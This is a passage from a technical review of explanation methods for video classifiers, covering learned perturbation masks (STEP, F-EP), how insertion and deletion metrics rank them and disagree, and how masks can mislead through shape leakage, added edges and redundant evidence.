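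The total area of a mask doesn't show whether the evidence is brief or confined to a small part of each frame. A mask that shows 17% of every frame has the same area as one that shows nearly three whole frames, so the comparison cannot confirm that convolutional networks rely on shorter events. The average of 28.0% is also close to the largest budget. If the search stopped at 30%, many clips must have needed the maximum, and some may have needed more.

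The optimiser may also have worked less well on the recurrent network because Li and colleagues had blocked the gradient through its memory. If the block is complete, the gradient for the mask in frame 3 comes only from the prediction at step 3. Showing an object in frame 3 also affects the predictions at steps 4 to 16 through the network's memory, but the gradient omits this effect. The optimised mask may therefore show the same object again in later frames when showing it once would be enough. This could explain part of the difference between 17.0% and 28.0%.

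Masks for smaller budgets can be more informative than the averages. In 2021 Li and colleagues found clips in which 5% of the pixels were enough for a high class probability. In a basketball clip from UCF101-24, the most decisive region was the backboard, not the player. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the action from the scene. The boxes surround people, so the pointing game counts such a mask as a miss, a problem Petsiuk and colleagues had raised.

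A person has to recognize that the region is a backboard, and one mask doesn't show whether the network uses backboards in general. *Spatial Temporal Concept Based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (2023) addresses this by grouping similar pieces of many videos into concepts and scoring how much each concept matters to the network.

### How long the ellipsoid should be

The 2021 tests used 910 clips from UCF101-24, 500 object clips from EPIC-Kitchens and 1,000 clips from the 25 largest classes of Something-Something V2. A ResNet50-LSTM replaced the VGG16-LSTM. Li and colleagues varied the length of the ellipsoid and measured the insertion AUC, restoring the clip in patches of 7 by 7 pixels. A length of 0 means no ellipsoid penalty, and higher scores are better:

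| Length in frames | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, LSTM | Kitchen objects, R(2+1)D | Kitchen objects, LSTM | Something-Something, R(2+1)D | Something-Something, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.566 | 0.448 | 0.456 | 0.355 | 0.237 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.575 | 0.505 | 0.453 | 0.376 | 0.241 |
| 8 | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.520 | 0.455 | 0.389 | 0.245 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.573 | 0.509 | 0.446 | 0.384 | 0.242 |
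| 14 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.426 | 0.393 | 0.232 |

On R(2+1)D, the penalty helped at every length, and the choice between 5, 8 and 11 frames made little difference. Li and colleagues chose 8 using the same insertion test that they then used to compare STEP with other methods. This gives STEP a slight advantage, but a length of 5 would have led to similar scores.

The penalty made almost no difference on the LSTM and slightly lowered the score on the kitchen objects. Li and colleagues suggest that recurrent classifiers are less sensitive to changes in the input than 3D networks. This fits the earlier explanation of adversarial flicker. A 3D network compares neighbouring frames from its early layers on, so a mask that switches a region on and off can create false movement there. ResNet50 processes each frame separately, and the LSTM then combines features that describe whole frames.

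### Larger comparisons with other methods

To compare STEP with methods that give continuous maps, Li and colleagues added up its masks for budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and blurred the sum, so a pixel that stays visible even at 5% gets the highest value.

The strongest rivals were Grad-CAM and two gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient for 50 noisy copies of the clip and averages the squares. XRAI cuts the clip into connected regions and ranks each region by the integrated gradients inside it. The results on R(2+1)D, with the insertion AUC again measured in patches, were:

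| Method | Insertion, UCF101-24 | Insertion, kitchen objects | Insertion, Something-Something | Pointing game, UCF101-24 | Pointing game, kitchen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 | not given | not given |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 44.4% | 5.7% |
| XRAI | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46.7% | 8.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 48.3% | 7.8% |
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 56.1% | 9.4% |

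STEP did best in both pointing games, and on UCF101-24 its lead was clear. Its hit rate was almost the same with 910 clips as with 120, which makes the earlier result more credible. Its lead in the insertion test was less secure. When Li and colleagues restored the UCF101-24 clips in irregular pieces that follow the edges of objects, STEP scored 0.74 against 0.73 for SmoothGrad-Squared.

For the ResNet50-LSTM on UCF101-24, STEP hit the box in 53.1% of cases, compared with 46.9% for XRAI, the next best method. The leading methods had nearly the same insertion scores. On UCF101-24, STEP and XRAI both scored 0.57 and SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.58.

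Something-Something V2 was the worst case for STEP, which scored 0.39 on R(2+1)D, while Grad-CAM scored 0.54 with only two distinct maps in time. The dataset's classes depend on movement, which should have given STEP an advantage because it has a separate mask for each frame. Li and colleagues conclude that 3D networks may depend on regions that are continuous in space and time rather than on separate regions in particular frames. They also observe that smooth, continuous maps generally do well in the insertion test, perhaps because restoring a connected region makes the network respond sooner. On this second reading, Grad-CAM's score depends partly on the smoothness and continuity of its maps and doesn't prove that it located the evidence better.

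The choice of replacement content may also explain the gap. STEP optimises its masks against a blurred copy of the clip, which preserves coarse movement, so a mask can leave out a moving hand and use its area for details. The insertion test starts from the average of the training data, where nothing moves, so the score stays low until the hand appears late in the test. Grad-CAM uses no replacement content, so it doesn't have this mismatch. Repeating the insertion test with a blurred starting clip would show how much of the gap comes from the mismatch.

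In another test on UCF101-24, Li and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each clip and trained a new R(2+1)D on them, repeating this for shares from 5% to 90%. The better a map locates useful evidence, the more accurate the new network should be. With 5% or 10% of the pixels, the network trained on STEP's selection was clearly more accurate than those trained on other methods' selections. Its lead over Grad-CAM shrank when 30% or more of the pixels were kept.

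Retraining avoids one weakness of the insertion test, because the new network has learned to deal with partly hidden clips. But it also allows the network to infer the class from the position and shape of the visible region, because Li and colleagues compute the map for the correct class, even on the test clips. If the masks for basketball usually show a patch near the top of the frame, the new network can learn to associate that position with basketball, whatever the patch contains. Methods whose masks depend strongly on the class benefit most. A control that keeps the shape of each mask but fills it with pixels from an unrelated clip would measure the effect.

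The larger tests give stronger evidence for the ellipsoid penalty on R(2+1)D than for STEP over its rivals. The search for smoother masks continued after this penalty. In *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021) still described consistency across space and time as the main challenge in explaining video classifiers, and they changed the gradient to achieve it.

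## 2021: smoother gradients and a test of the evaluation metrics

Lin and colleagues call their method frequency-based extremal perturbation (F-EP). It keeps the 2019 objective of raising the class score with a mask whose area stays within a fixed limit, but it filters the gradient before each mask update. They reason that networks respond to fine, noise-like detail as well as to shapes and objects, so the gradient is noisy, and repeated noisy updates make the mask noisy too.

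### The discrete cosine transform

The filter uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which engineers first developed for image compression. It rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from a constant to a fast flicker. A list of four numbers needs four patterns. Suppose the gradient at one mask position is 5, 1, 4, 0 over four frames. To find out how much of a pattern this list contains, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results:

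| Pattern | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Amount in 5, 1, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| Slow fall | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 | 2.45 |
| Fall and rise | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast flicker | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 | 3.31 |

For the slow fall, the amount is 5 × 0.653 + 1 × 0.271 − 4 × 0.271 − 0 × 0.653 = 2.45. Adding all four patterns in these amounts restores the original list. Adding only the first two gives 4.1, 3.2, 1.8, 0.9, which keeps the general decline but removes the flicker.

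F-EP applies the transform to the gradient of the whole clip, along height, width and time together. Each optimisation step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every mask value.
2. Convert the gradient into amounts of wave patterns.
3. Keep the slowest share r_l of the patterns along each axis and, optionally, the fastest share r_h. Set all other amounts to zero.
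4. Convert the remaining amounts back into a gradient and use it to update the mask.

The two shares apply to each axis separately, so r_l = 0.5 keeps only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the patterns. By the printed definition, a pattern counts as fast if it is fast along at least one axis, so r_h = 0.2 keeps 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of them. These include patterns that are uniform within each frame but alternate from one frame to the next, a flicker that a smooth mask should avoid.

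### Filtering the gradient or penalising the mask

A smoothness penalty, such as total variation or STEP's ellipsoid term, is only one term in the objective. The optimiser can still produce a rough mask if the gain in class score outweighs the penalty, so the result depends on the penalty's weight. With r_h = 0, F-EP keeps fast patterns out of every update, however much they would raise the score, so the optimiser in effect searches only among smooth masks. The coarse grid of 2019 worked in a similar way, but only within each frame, while the DCT also covers time. The user has to choose r_l and r_h instead of a penalty weight, and neither the clip nor the classifier determines them.

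Lin and colleagues describe filtering the gradient as equivalent to filtering the mask, because the DCT is linear, meaning that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. If the starting mask and all the updates contain no fast patterns, neither does their sum. But optimising an unfiltered mask and smoothing it at the end would generally give a different result, because each gradient depends on the mask at that step. If the optimisation produces an adversarial mask, smoothing it afterwards only spreads it out. F-EP computes each gradient on a mask that is already smooth, so it is more likely to avoid an adversarial mask.

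### How F-EP performed

The tests used R(2+1)D and TSM on UCF101-24, and R(2+1)D on kitchen objects from EPIC-Kitchens. Lin and colleagues used three measures. The first is the average drop in class probability when the classifier sees only the highlighted part of the clip, with any increase counted as zero. The second is the classifier's accuracy on these altered clips. The third, which they call spatiotemporal consistency, counts the highlighted pixels inside the boxes that people drew around the actor or object. The results on UCF101-24, in percent, were:

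| Method | Drop, R(2+1)D | Drop, TSM | Accuracy, R(2+1)D | Accuracy, TSM | Consistency, R(2+1)D | Consistency, TSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 42.7 | 88.6 | 58.1 | 11.2 | 28.9 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.3 | 24.1 | 58.3 | 74.8 | 35.1 | 17.4 |
| Extremal perturbations | 37.9 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
| STEP | 34.2 | 39.9 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| F-EP | 32.9 | 33.3 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 74.6 |

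F-EP beat both older mask methods on every measure. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all left the accuracy below 7%. However, their maps consist of sparse pixels, and using such a map as a mask, as the first two measures do, hides nearly the whole clip. The mask methods have an advantage on these measures because they optimise the class score on a clip altered in much the same way.

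Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a different weighting, preserved TSM's confidence and accuracy best, although few of its highlighted pixels lay inside the boxes. Lin and colleagues explain that the background in UCF101-24 is often enough to identify the action, so a network doesn't need to use the person. In those cases, the consistency measure, like the pointing game, penalises a map that correctly highlights the background. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, similarly argue that better overlap with a lesion in medical scans does not by itself establish that a classifier relies on the lesion more.

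The measure doesn't capture consistency over time very well either. Suppose the box contains 10 pixels in each of two frames. A mask that covers all 10 in the first frame and none in the second gets the same count as a mask that covers 5 in each, although the first mask flickers.

On the kitchen objects, F-EP reached a consistency of 67.8%, against 61.0% for STEP and 27.2% for Grad-CAM. The accuracy on the highlighted parts was 44.4% for F-EP and 43.8% for STEP, while Grad-CAM did better than both, with 48.0%. These results used only slow patterns, with r_l = 0.7. Changing r_l while keeping r_h at 0 had the following effect:

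| r_l | Consistency, % |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.5 |
| 0.2 | 58.8 |
| 0.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 |
| 0.6 | 62.7 |
| 0.7 | 67.8 |
| 0.8 | 63.5 |

The result at the best value is more than four points higher than at the neighbouring values. Lin and colleagues chose the shares on a validation set, but the ablation and the main comparison report the same 67.8%, so both may have used the same clips. With r_l at 0.6 or 0.8, the lead over STEP would have been about two points instead of seven.

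Adding fast patterns did not help on this dataset. The 18 combinations of slow and fast patterns scored between 61.7% and 63.0%, all below the best result without fast patterns. On UCF101-24, the chosen settings included some fast patterns, with r_h = 0.2 for R(2+1)D and 0.1 for TSM.

One of the combinations also gives reason to doubt that filtering alone caused the improvement. With r_l = 0.5 and r_h = 0.4, the printed definition removes only 0.6³ − 0.5³ = 9% of the patterns, yet consistency was 61.7%, compared with 58.0% for unfiltered extremal perturbations. The removed patterns may have been unusually harmful. But F-EP also used a different step size and sigma from STEP, and these could explain part of the gain if the unfiltered method did not use F-EP's values.

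### Brief and small evidence

A slow pattern cannot represent a brief event accurately. If only frame 3 of a four-frame clip matters, the gradient might be 0, 0, 1, 0. Keeping only the two slowest patterns turns it into 0.07, 0.18, 0.32, 0.43, with the largest value in frame 4, where the original gradient was zero.

The distortion is smaller in longer clips. With 16 frames and r_l = 0.5, the fastest remaining pattern in time repeats every 4.6 frames, so the narrowest peak is about two frames wide. This is shorter than the effective length of STEP's original ellipsoid but still too long to single out the moment when a hand releases a plate. Evidence that is both brief and small within the frame is distorted more. A gradient at one mask position in one frame keeps about half its height along each of the three axes, or one eighth overall, and the rest spreads to the surrounding positions.

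F-EP can still capture fine texture, because the filter limits how quickly the mask changes, not the picture under it. A smooth mask can show a finely patterned cloth in full detail. F-EP may miss evidence that is scattered across small spots or visible only briefly.

Lin and colleagues expect smooth masks to follow an object because most frames contain it, but this is often untrue in the kitchen clips. They report that F-EP marks something in every frame, even when the object is absent, and that this lowers the classifier's confidence. In a clip labelled *cupboard*, for instance, it also marked a closet. They acknowledge that interpretability and faithfulness can conflict. In one example, the unfiltered mask kept the class probability at 1.0, while the smoother F-EP mask reduced it to 0.85.

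F-EP also had the lowest deletion AUC in their comparison, which they took as evidence that its maps were more faithful. In the same year, Li and colleagues stopped using the deletion metric because they considered it unreliable.

### Why the metrics disagree

When Li and colleagues scored the same maps with different versions of the insertion and deletion metrics, the rankings of the methods were inconsistent. The versions differ in three ways:

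- They restore pixels or remove them.
- They start with the most important pixels or the least important ones.
- They work in square patches or in superpixels, irregular pieces that follow the edges of objects. Each frame has about 256 pieces in either case.

Only four of the eight combinations are distinct, because restoring pixels from most to least important produces the same altered clips, in reverse order, as removing them from least to most important. *READ* (2026), which presents an attribution method for video, therefore omits the version of deletion that removes the least important pixels first.

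Many papers, such as *Believe The HiPe* (2021), use different replacement content for the two metrics, as Petsiuk and colleagues did. Li and colleagues used the mean of the training data for both, so a difference in replacement content doesn't explain the disagreement in their experiments.

The two metrics differ more basically in which part of the clip the classifier sees. After a fifth of the steps, insertion shows the 20% of the clip that the map ranks highest, and deletion shows the other 80%. In the plate clip, either of two frames is enough for a correct answer. If a map ranks only one of them highly, the score rises early in the insertion test. In the deletion test, the score stays high after that frame is removed because the classifier can still see the other one. A map can therefore do well on one metric and badly on the other even when both work properly.

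Rankings can also reverse because of the pixels' surroundings. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four saliency methods and a simple edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. When they replaced the most relevant pixels first with the mean colour, the edge detector did poorly. When they replaced the least relevant pixels first, it was among the best, although it doesn't use the classifier. They explain that an edge detector gives large flat areas low relevance, and replacing these areas with the mean colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge changes the edge's contrast without removing it.

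In Li and colleagues' deletion test, random maps did better on average than Grad-CAM. They attribute this to adversarial inputs, because removing small, scattered pieces can make the classifier's score collapse even if the pieces lie in unimportant areas. They also show one clip with 20% of its pixels removed, either in random holes or from the regions Grad-CAM highlighted. The version with random holes was easier for a person to recognise, but the classifier gave it a lower score.

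This is good evidence that something other than lost information lowers the score, and it agrees with the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues later measured on photographs. It is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM's ranking was right, because Grad-CAM's regions are large and connected while the random holes are scattered, so the two maps differ in shape as well as in the information they contain. Moving each Grad-CAM map to a random position would give a fairer control. Human recognition is also a doubtful standard here, since a network may depend on details that people ignore.

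### Measuring the reliability of a metric

Li and colleagues base their reliability measure on two assumptions, which they call axioms. For any single clip, a map from a reasonable method should be more faithful than a random map. Across clips, the ranking of the methods should stay the same. For N clips and M methods, they calculate the measure in four steps:

1. Score all N × M maps with the metric under test, and score one random map for each clip.
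2. For each clip p, calculate w_p, the share of the M methods that beat the random map.
3. For each pair of clips p and q, calculate ρ_pq, the Spearman correlation between the methods' scores on the two clips. It is 1 if both clips rank the methods in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.
4. Average these correlations over all pairs, giving each pair the weight w_p × w_q.

The formula is

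α = Σ w_p w_q ρ_pq / Σ w_p w_q,

where both sums run over all pairs of different clips. In a made-up example with three methods and three clips, where higher scores are better, the metric might give these results:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C | Random map | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clip 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Clip 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

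Clips 1 and 2 agree completely, and clip 3 reverses their order. The correlations are therefore 1, −1 and −1, with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/9, and

α = (2/3 − 1/3 − 2/9) / (2/3 + 1/3 + 2/9) = 1/11 = 0.09.

Without the weights, the average would be −0.33. The weights reduce the influence of clip 3, on which only one method beats the random map.

Li and colleagues applied the measure to insertion and deletion, each with patches and with superpixels. They used maps from Grad-CAM and four gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. They left out their own method, STEP, so how consistently a metric ranked it did not affect their choice. In their bar chart of α, deletion is much less reliable than insertion. Using superpixels instead of patches made almost no difference for insertion and made deletion slightly more reliable. They therefore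 kept both versions of insertion and dropped deletion.

### The ranking by insertion

With three datasets, two classifiers and two kinds of pieces, the insertion test gave 12 comparisons. STEP came first on its own in three of them and shared first place in another. Grad-CAM came first in four, all of them on R(2+1)D. Averaging the published scores over the datasets and both kinds of pieces gives:

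| Method | Type | R(2+1)D | ResNet50-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Optimised mask | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | Activations | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| XRAI | Gradients, by region | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradients | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Excitation backprop | Modified backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradients | Gradients | 0.42 | 0.39 |
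| Random map | None | 0.16 | 0.21 |

STEP is one of the better methods but not clearly the best. Its average on R(2+1)D is below Grad-CAM's because of its low scores on Something-Something V2. On the LSTM, six methods lie within about 0.02 of one another. Li and colleagues list RISE among the methods that suit video but did not test it or any other method based on random masks, so the study doesn't show whether optimising a mask works better than sampling many.

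### What the reliability measure assumes

The assumption that reasonable methods beat random maps presupposes part of what the evaluation should test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues in which several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings after retraining. If a method is no better than chance on some clips, a correct metric will give those clips less weight in α.

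The weights don't fully enforce this assumption. Suppose only one method in five beats the random map on every clip. Each pair then has weight 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, which cancels out of the formula, so the metric gets the same α as one for which all five methods beat the random map on every clip. The measure therefore penalises failures to beat the random map only when they are more common on some clips than on others.

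The assumption of a constant ranking is also questionable for video. Grad-CAM produces only two distinct maps over time on R(2+1)D, so it may work well when the evidence is visible throughout the clip and badly when a single frame decides the answer. A correct metric would then rank it differently on the two kinds of clip, which would lower α.

A consistent metric can also be wrong. For example, a metric that ignored the classifier and measured only how smooth a map is would probably rank Grad-CAM above plain gradients, and both above a random map, on nearly every clip, and so get a high α. This possibility is relevant to insertion, the metric Li and colleagues chose, because they observe that smooth, continuous maps tend to score well on it.

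Tomsett and colleagues had already distinguished a metric's reliability, the consistency of its results, from its validity, whether it measures what it should. They used a similar measure of agreement between images, Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement. Alpha was 0.37 for the deletion metric that replaces pixels with the mean colour, starting with the most relevant. Adding the edge detector raised alpha to 0.48 because it ranked low on most images. This made the metric appear more reliable, even though the edge detector's map has nothing to do with the classifier. Both values are well below 0.65, a common minimum for this statistic.

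Their results also do not show that deletion is less reliable in general. Without the edge detector, agreement was 0.37 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.23 when they removed the least relevant first, which corresponds to insertion. When they replaced the removed pixels with random colours, agreement was 0.13 for deletion and 0.28 for insertion. They removed at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels, so these figures cover only a tenth of a full deletion or insertion curve. Still, the figures suggest that the reliability of each metric depends on the replacement, and Li and colleagues tested only one replacement. Picard and colleagues also cite a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement.

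Resistance to adversarial effects is useful, because a score that collapses when scattered, unimportant pixels are removed reveals little about the evidence in the intact clip, but it doesn't make a metric faithful to the model. Insertion also produces clips unlike the training data, especially in its first steps, when only a few patches are visible on an empty background. *Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that both insertion and deletion are likely to produce such outliers, and uses blurred replacements to reduce the problem. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for the insertion curve and argues that a high score shows only that the visible pixels are sufficient. The network may reach the same answer through a different computation from the one it used on the intact picture.

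Researchers still disagree about which metric to prefer. In 2026, Vasu and colleagues chose deletion because insertion favours larger masks. *Poly-CAM* instead proposes subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and *READ* does this for video. However, very different maps can get the same combined score. A map that scores 0.80 for insertion and 0.40 for deletion gets 0.40, as does one that scores 0.50 and 0.10, although the first is much better at finding sufficient evidence and the second at finding necessary evidence. *READ* therefore also plots the insertion and deletion curves separately.

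A direct test of validity would need a classifier whose evidence is known in advance. Tomsett and colleagues tried this in early experiments with images generated by fixed rules. They could obtain the true saliency maps only for very simple models, and the results differed from those for more complex models and datasets.

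## 2018 to 2026: how learned masks were found to mislead

A mask can mislead even when the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose a network receives 16 frames and gives a score of 1 if frame 3 or frame 9 is visible, and 0 otherwise. As in the earlier plate example, the smallest masks depend on whether the classifier needs either frame or both:

| Rule | Smallest preservation mask | Smallest deletion mask |
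|---|---|---|
| Frame 3 or frame 9 | Keeps frame 3, or keeps frame 9 | Hides both |
| Frame 3 and frame 9 | Keeps both | Hides frame 3, or hides frame 9 |

A preservation mask that keeps only frame 3 is correct under the "or" rule, but it can easily mislead a user into thinking the network ignores frame 9. A deletion mask that hides only frame 3 can lead to the same mistake under the "and" rule. Computing both masks shows which rule the network follows.

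### Several masks can be equally good

Small differences in the mask's starting values can decide which frame the optimiser selects. If the mask can take values between 0 and 1, a simple version of the "or" rule gives the score 1 − (1 − m₃)(1 − m₉). Raising m₃ then increases the score at the rate 1 − m₉, and raising m₉ increases it at the rate 1 − m₃. Suppose m₃ starts at 0.5 and m₉ at 0.4. The rates are 0.6 and 0.5, so m₃ grows faster under plain gradient descent. Once m₃ reaches 1, the score no longer depends on m₉, and the area penalty pushes m₉ down to 0, so the finished mask shows only frame 3.

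The optimiser can also get stuck. In the deletion game under the "or" rule, hiding one frame changes nothing while the other is fully visible. If both mask values start at 1, both gradients are zero, so the optimiser never moves towards hiding both frames, even though that would work. The same problem occurs in the preservation game under the "and" rule if the mask starts empty.

Real classifiers sometimes behave like the "or" rule. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches each and looked for minimal sufficient regions, which keep at least 90% of the class probability and have no smaller part that does. They used beam search, which starts from promising patches, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step.

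For about 80% of the photographs, a VGG classifier needed at most 10 patches, a fifth of the picture. When Shitole and colleagues instead chose the patches using Grad-CAM or I-GOS, the 2019 mask method, 10 patches were enough for only about 50%. I-GOS therefore often missed a small region that was sufficient, although reducing its masks to coarse patches removed some of their detail.

It is less clear how many photographs have several sufficient regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two per photograph that share no patch. This is inconsistent with their breakdown, which lists one region for 79% of the photographs, two for 15%, three for 2% and four for 1%, an average of about 1.2. By that breakdown, 18% of the photographs have at least two separate sufficient regions, and 31% do if the regions may share one patch. A wider search might find more, since one that kept 3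 combinations instead of 15 found separate regions in only 13%.

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people could use a single map to predict the classifier's behaviour. They showed 60 students ten photographs, each in two versions with different parts covered, and asked which version the network would score higher. Students averaged 5.4 correct answers with I-GOS masks and 5.3 with Grad-CAM maps, where guessing would give 5. Both groups were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A third group averaged 8.6 with structured attention graphs. These diagrams show up to three sufficient regions and how the score falls as patches are removed from each. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that neither I-GOS nor Grad-CAM changed performance significantly compared with no explanation.

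Besides showing several regions, the graph had the advantage of giving scores for partly covered pictures, which is close to what the students were asked. Another group, who saw only the sufficient regions, did significantly worse than the students with the full graph. The experiment therefore shows that one mask was not enough for this task, but not how much a few more masks would help.

Results from Vasu and colleagues suggest that redundant evidence is common in video. They tested a TSM classifier on EPIC-Kitchens with masks that select pixels. Showing only the selected pixels preserved the classifier's answer for the object in 97% of clips. Hiding those pixels changed the answer in only 44%, so it stayed the same in 56%. In at least 97 + 56 − 100 = 53% of clips, then, the selected pixels and the remaining ones were each enough on their own. On EGTEA Gaze+, another collection of kitchen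 videos, the same calculation gives at least 74%. Some of this redundancy may come from the blur, which leaves coarse evidence in the hidden areas.

Repeated runs can produce different masks with similar scores. Under the "or" rule, a mask that keeps only frame 3 gets the same score as one that keeps only frame 9. Vasu and colleagues optimised masks with three random seeds, and the standard deviation of the insertion and deletion scores was at most 0.035 on EGTEA and 0.062 on Something-Something V2. On EGTEA, changing the pixel budget from 26% to 79% changed the scores by at most 0.006. They did not report how much the masks overlapped. Their settings also start every mask value at about 0.27, so the runs with different seeds may have been nearly identical. Bansal and colleagues had already found that masks for photographs can change with the seed without the average scores showing it.

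### The outline can carry evidence

A mask removes content, but its shape can also add information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a task in which a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and a deletion test then covers it. If the cover is black, its position still reveals the answer, so a network retrained on the covered pictures can get every answer right without seeing the object.

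They express the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. With C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered picture,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information the altered picture contains about the class. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information its pixels add once the mask is known, I(C; M) is the information in the mask alone, and I(C; M | x′) is the information the mask adds once the altered picture is known.

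In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the mask reveals 1 bit, enough to determine the class, and the remaining pixels add nothing. If the cover is black, the altered picture already shows where the mask is, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filled area looks exactly like the background, the altered picture doesn't show where the mask is, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

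Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask's shape reveals about an image's class by training a network on mask shapes alone. The masks came from saliency maps of small photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak with a fill that is harder to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If several neighbouring pixels are missing, they solve a system of equations to find all the values together. They used this evaluation method, called ROAD, to rank eight gradient-based methods, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. When they filled the removed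 pixels with a constant colour and retrained the classifier, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings also stayed nearly the same without retraining, which reduced the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

This fill may work less well for learned masks. The pixels that gradient maps rank highest are often scattered, so many of them have visible neighbours. A smooth mask hides large connected areas, and averaging from the edges turns each one into a featureless patch with a recognisable outline. The experiment also used only photographs. Li and colleagues' retraining test on clips could have the same leak, but they did not check by training a network on the mask shapes alone.

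A frozen classifier cannot learn what mask shapes mean, but edges created by the mask can still affect its answer. If x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·b, the change from one pixel to the next is approximately

(change in x̂) = m × (change in x) + (1 − m) × (change in b) + (x − b) × (change in m).

The last product comes entirely from the mask. Suppose a plain wall has a brightness of 0.8 and the replacement is black. If the mask drops from 1 to 0 between two pixels, it creates a step of 0.8 that was not in the photograph. If it drops gradually over eight pixels, each step is only 0.1. If the replacement is a blurred copy, the hidden part of the wall also has a brightness of 0.8, so there is no step. In a clip, the same effect between frames creates the false movement described earlier.

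Smooth masks reduce these edges but can't separate a fine pattern from irrelevant detail around it. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues introduced CartoonX, which instead applies the mask to wavelets, small wave patterns that together make up the picture, and keeps as few of them as possible. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) describes the resulting pictures as mostly smooth areas, whereas the same approach with pixels gives jittery results.

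The simplest wavelets show how this prevents new edges. They describe the row of pixels 6, 6, 2, 2 by its average (4), how far each half is above or below that average (2), and the difference between the pixels within each half (0). A wavelet mask can shrink the 2 to 1, which gives 5, 5, 3, 3 and weakens the edge without moving it. The mask cannot create an edge between the first two pixels, because their difference is 0 and multiplying 0 by any mask value gives 0. A pixel mask can create one, for example by replacing the first pixel with black, which gives 0, 6, 2, 2.

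Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, 2022) introduce ShearletX, which masks shearlets instead of wavelets. Shearlets are elongated and directional, so they represent edges more efficiently. The researchers prove that masking the shearlets of an idealised, continuous image cannot create new edges. They also define a hallucination score, which measures how many edges in an explanation were absent from the original image, and report that ShearletX did better on it than earlier masks.

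The proof has two limits. In a pixel image, masking can still strengthen a weak edge. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 1, 2, 3, 4, using the simplest wavelets to remove the differences within each half gives 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, so the middle step grows from 1 to 2. The proof also covers only the final picture shown to the user. During optimisation, ShearletX replaces the hidden shearlets with noise, and the classifier can respond to patterns in that noise. Both CartoonX and ShearletX are methods for photographs.

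### A plausible map may not depend on the model

An edge detector can produce a plausible map of a photograph without using the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network has learned. They randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the trained weights. A related test retrains the network with shuffled labels, which should also change the maps.

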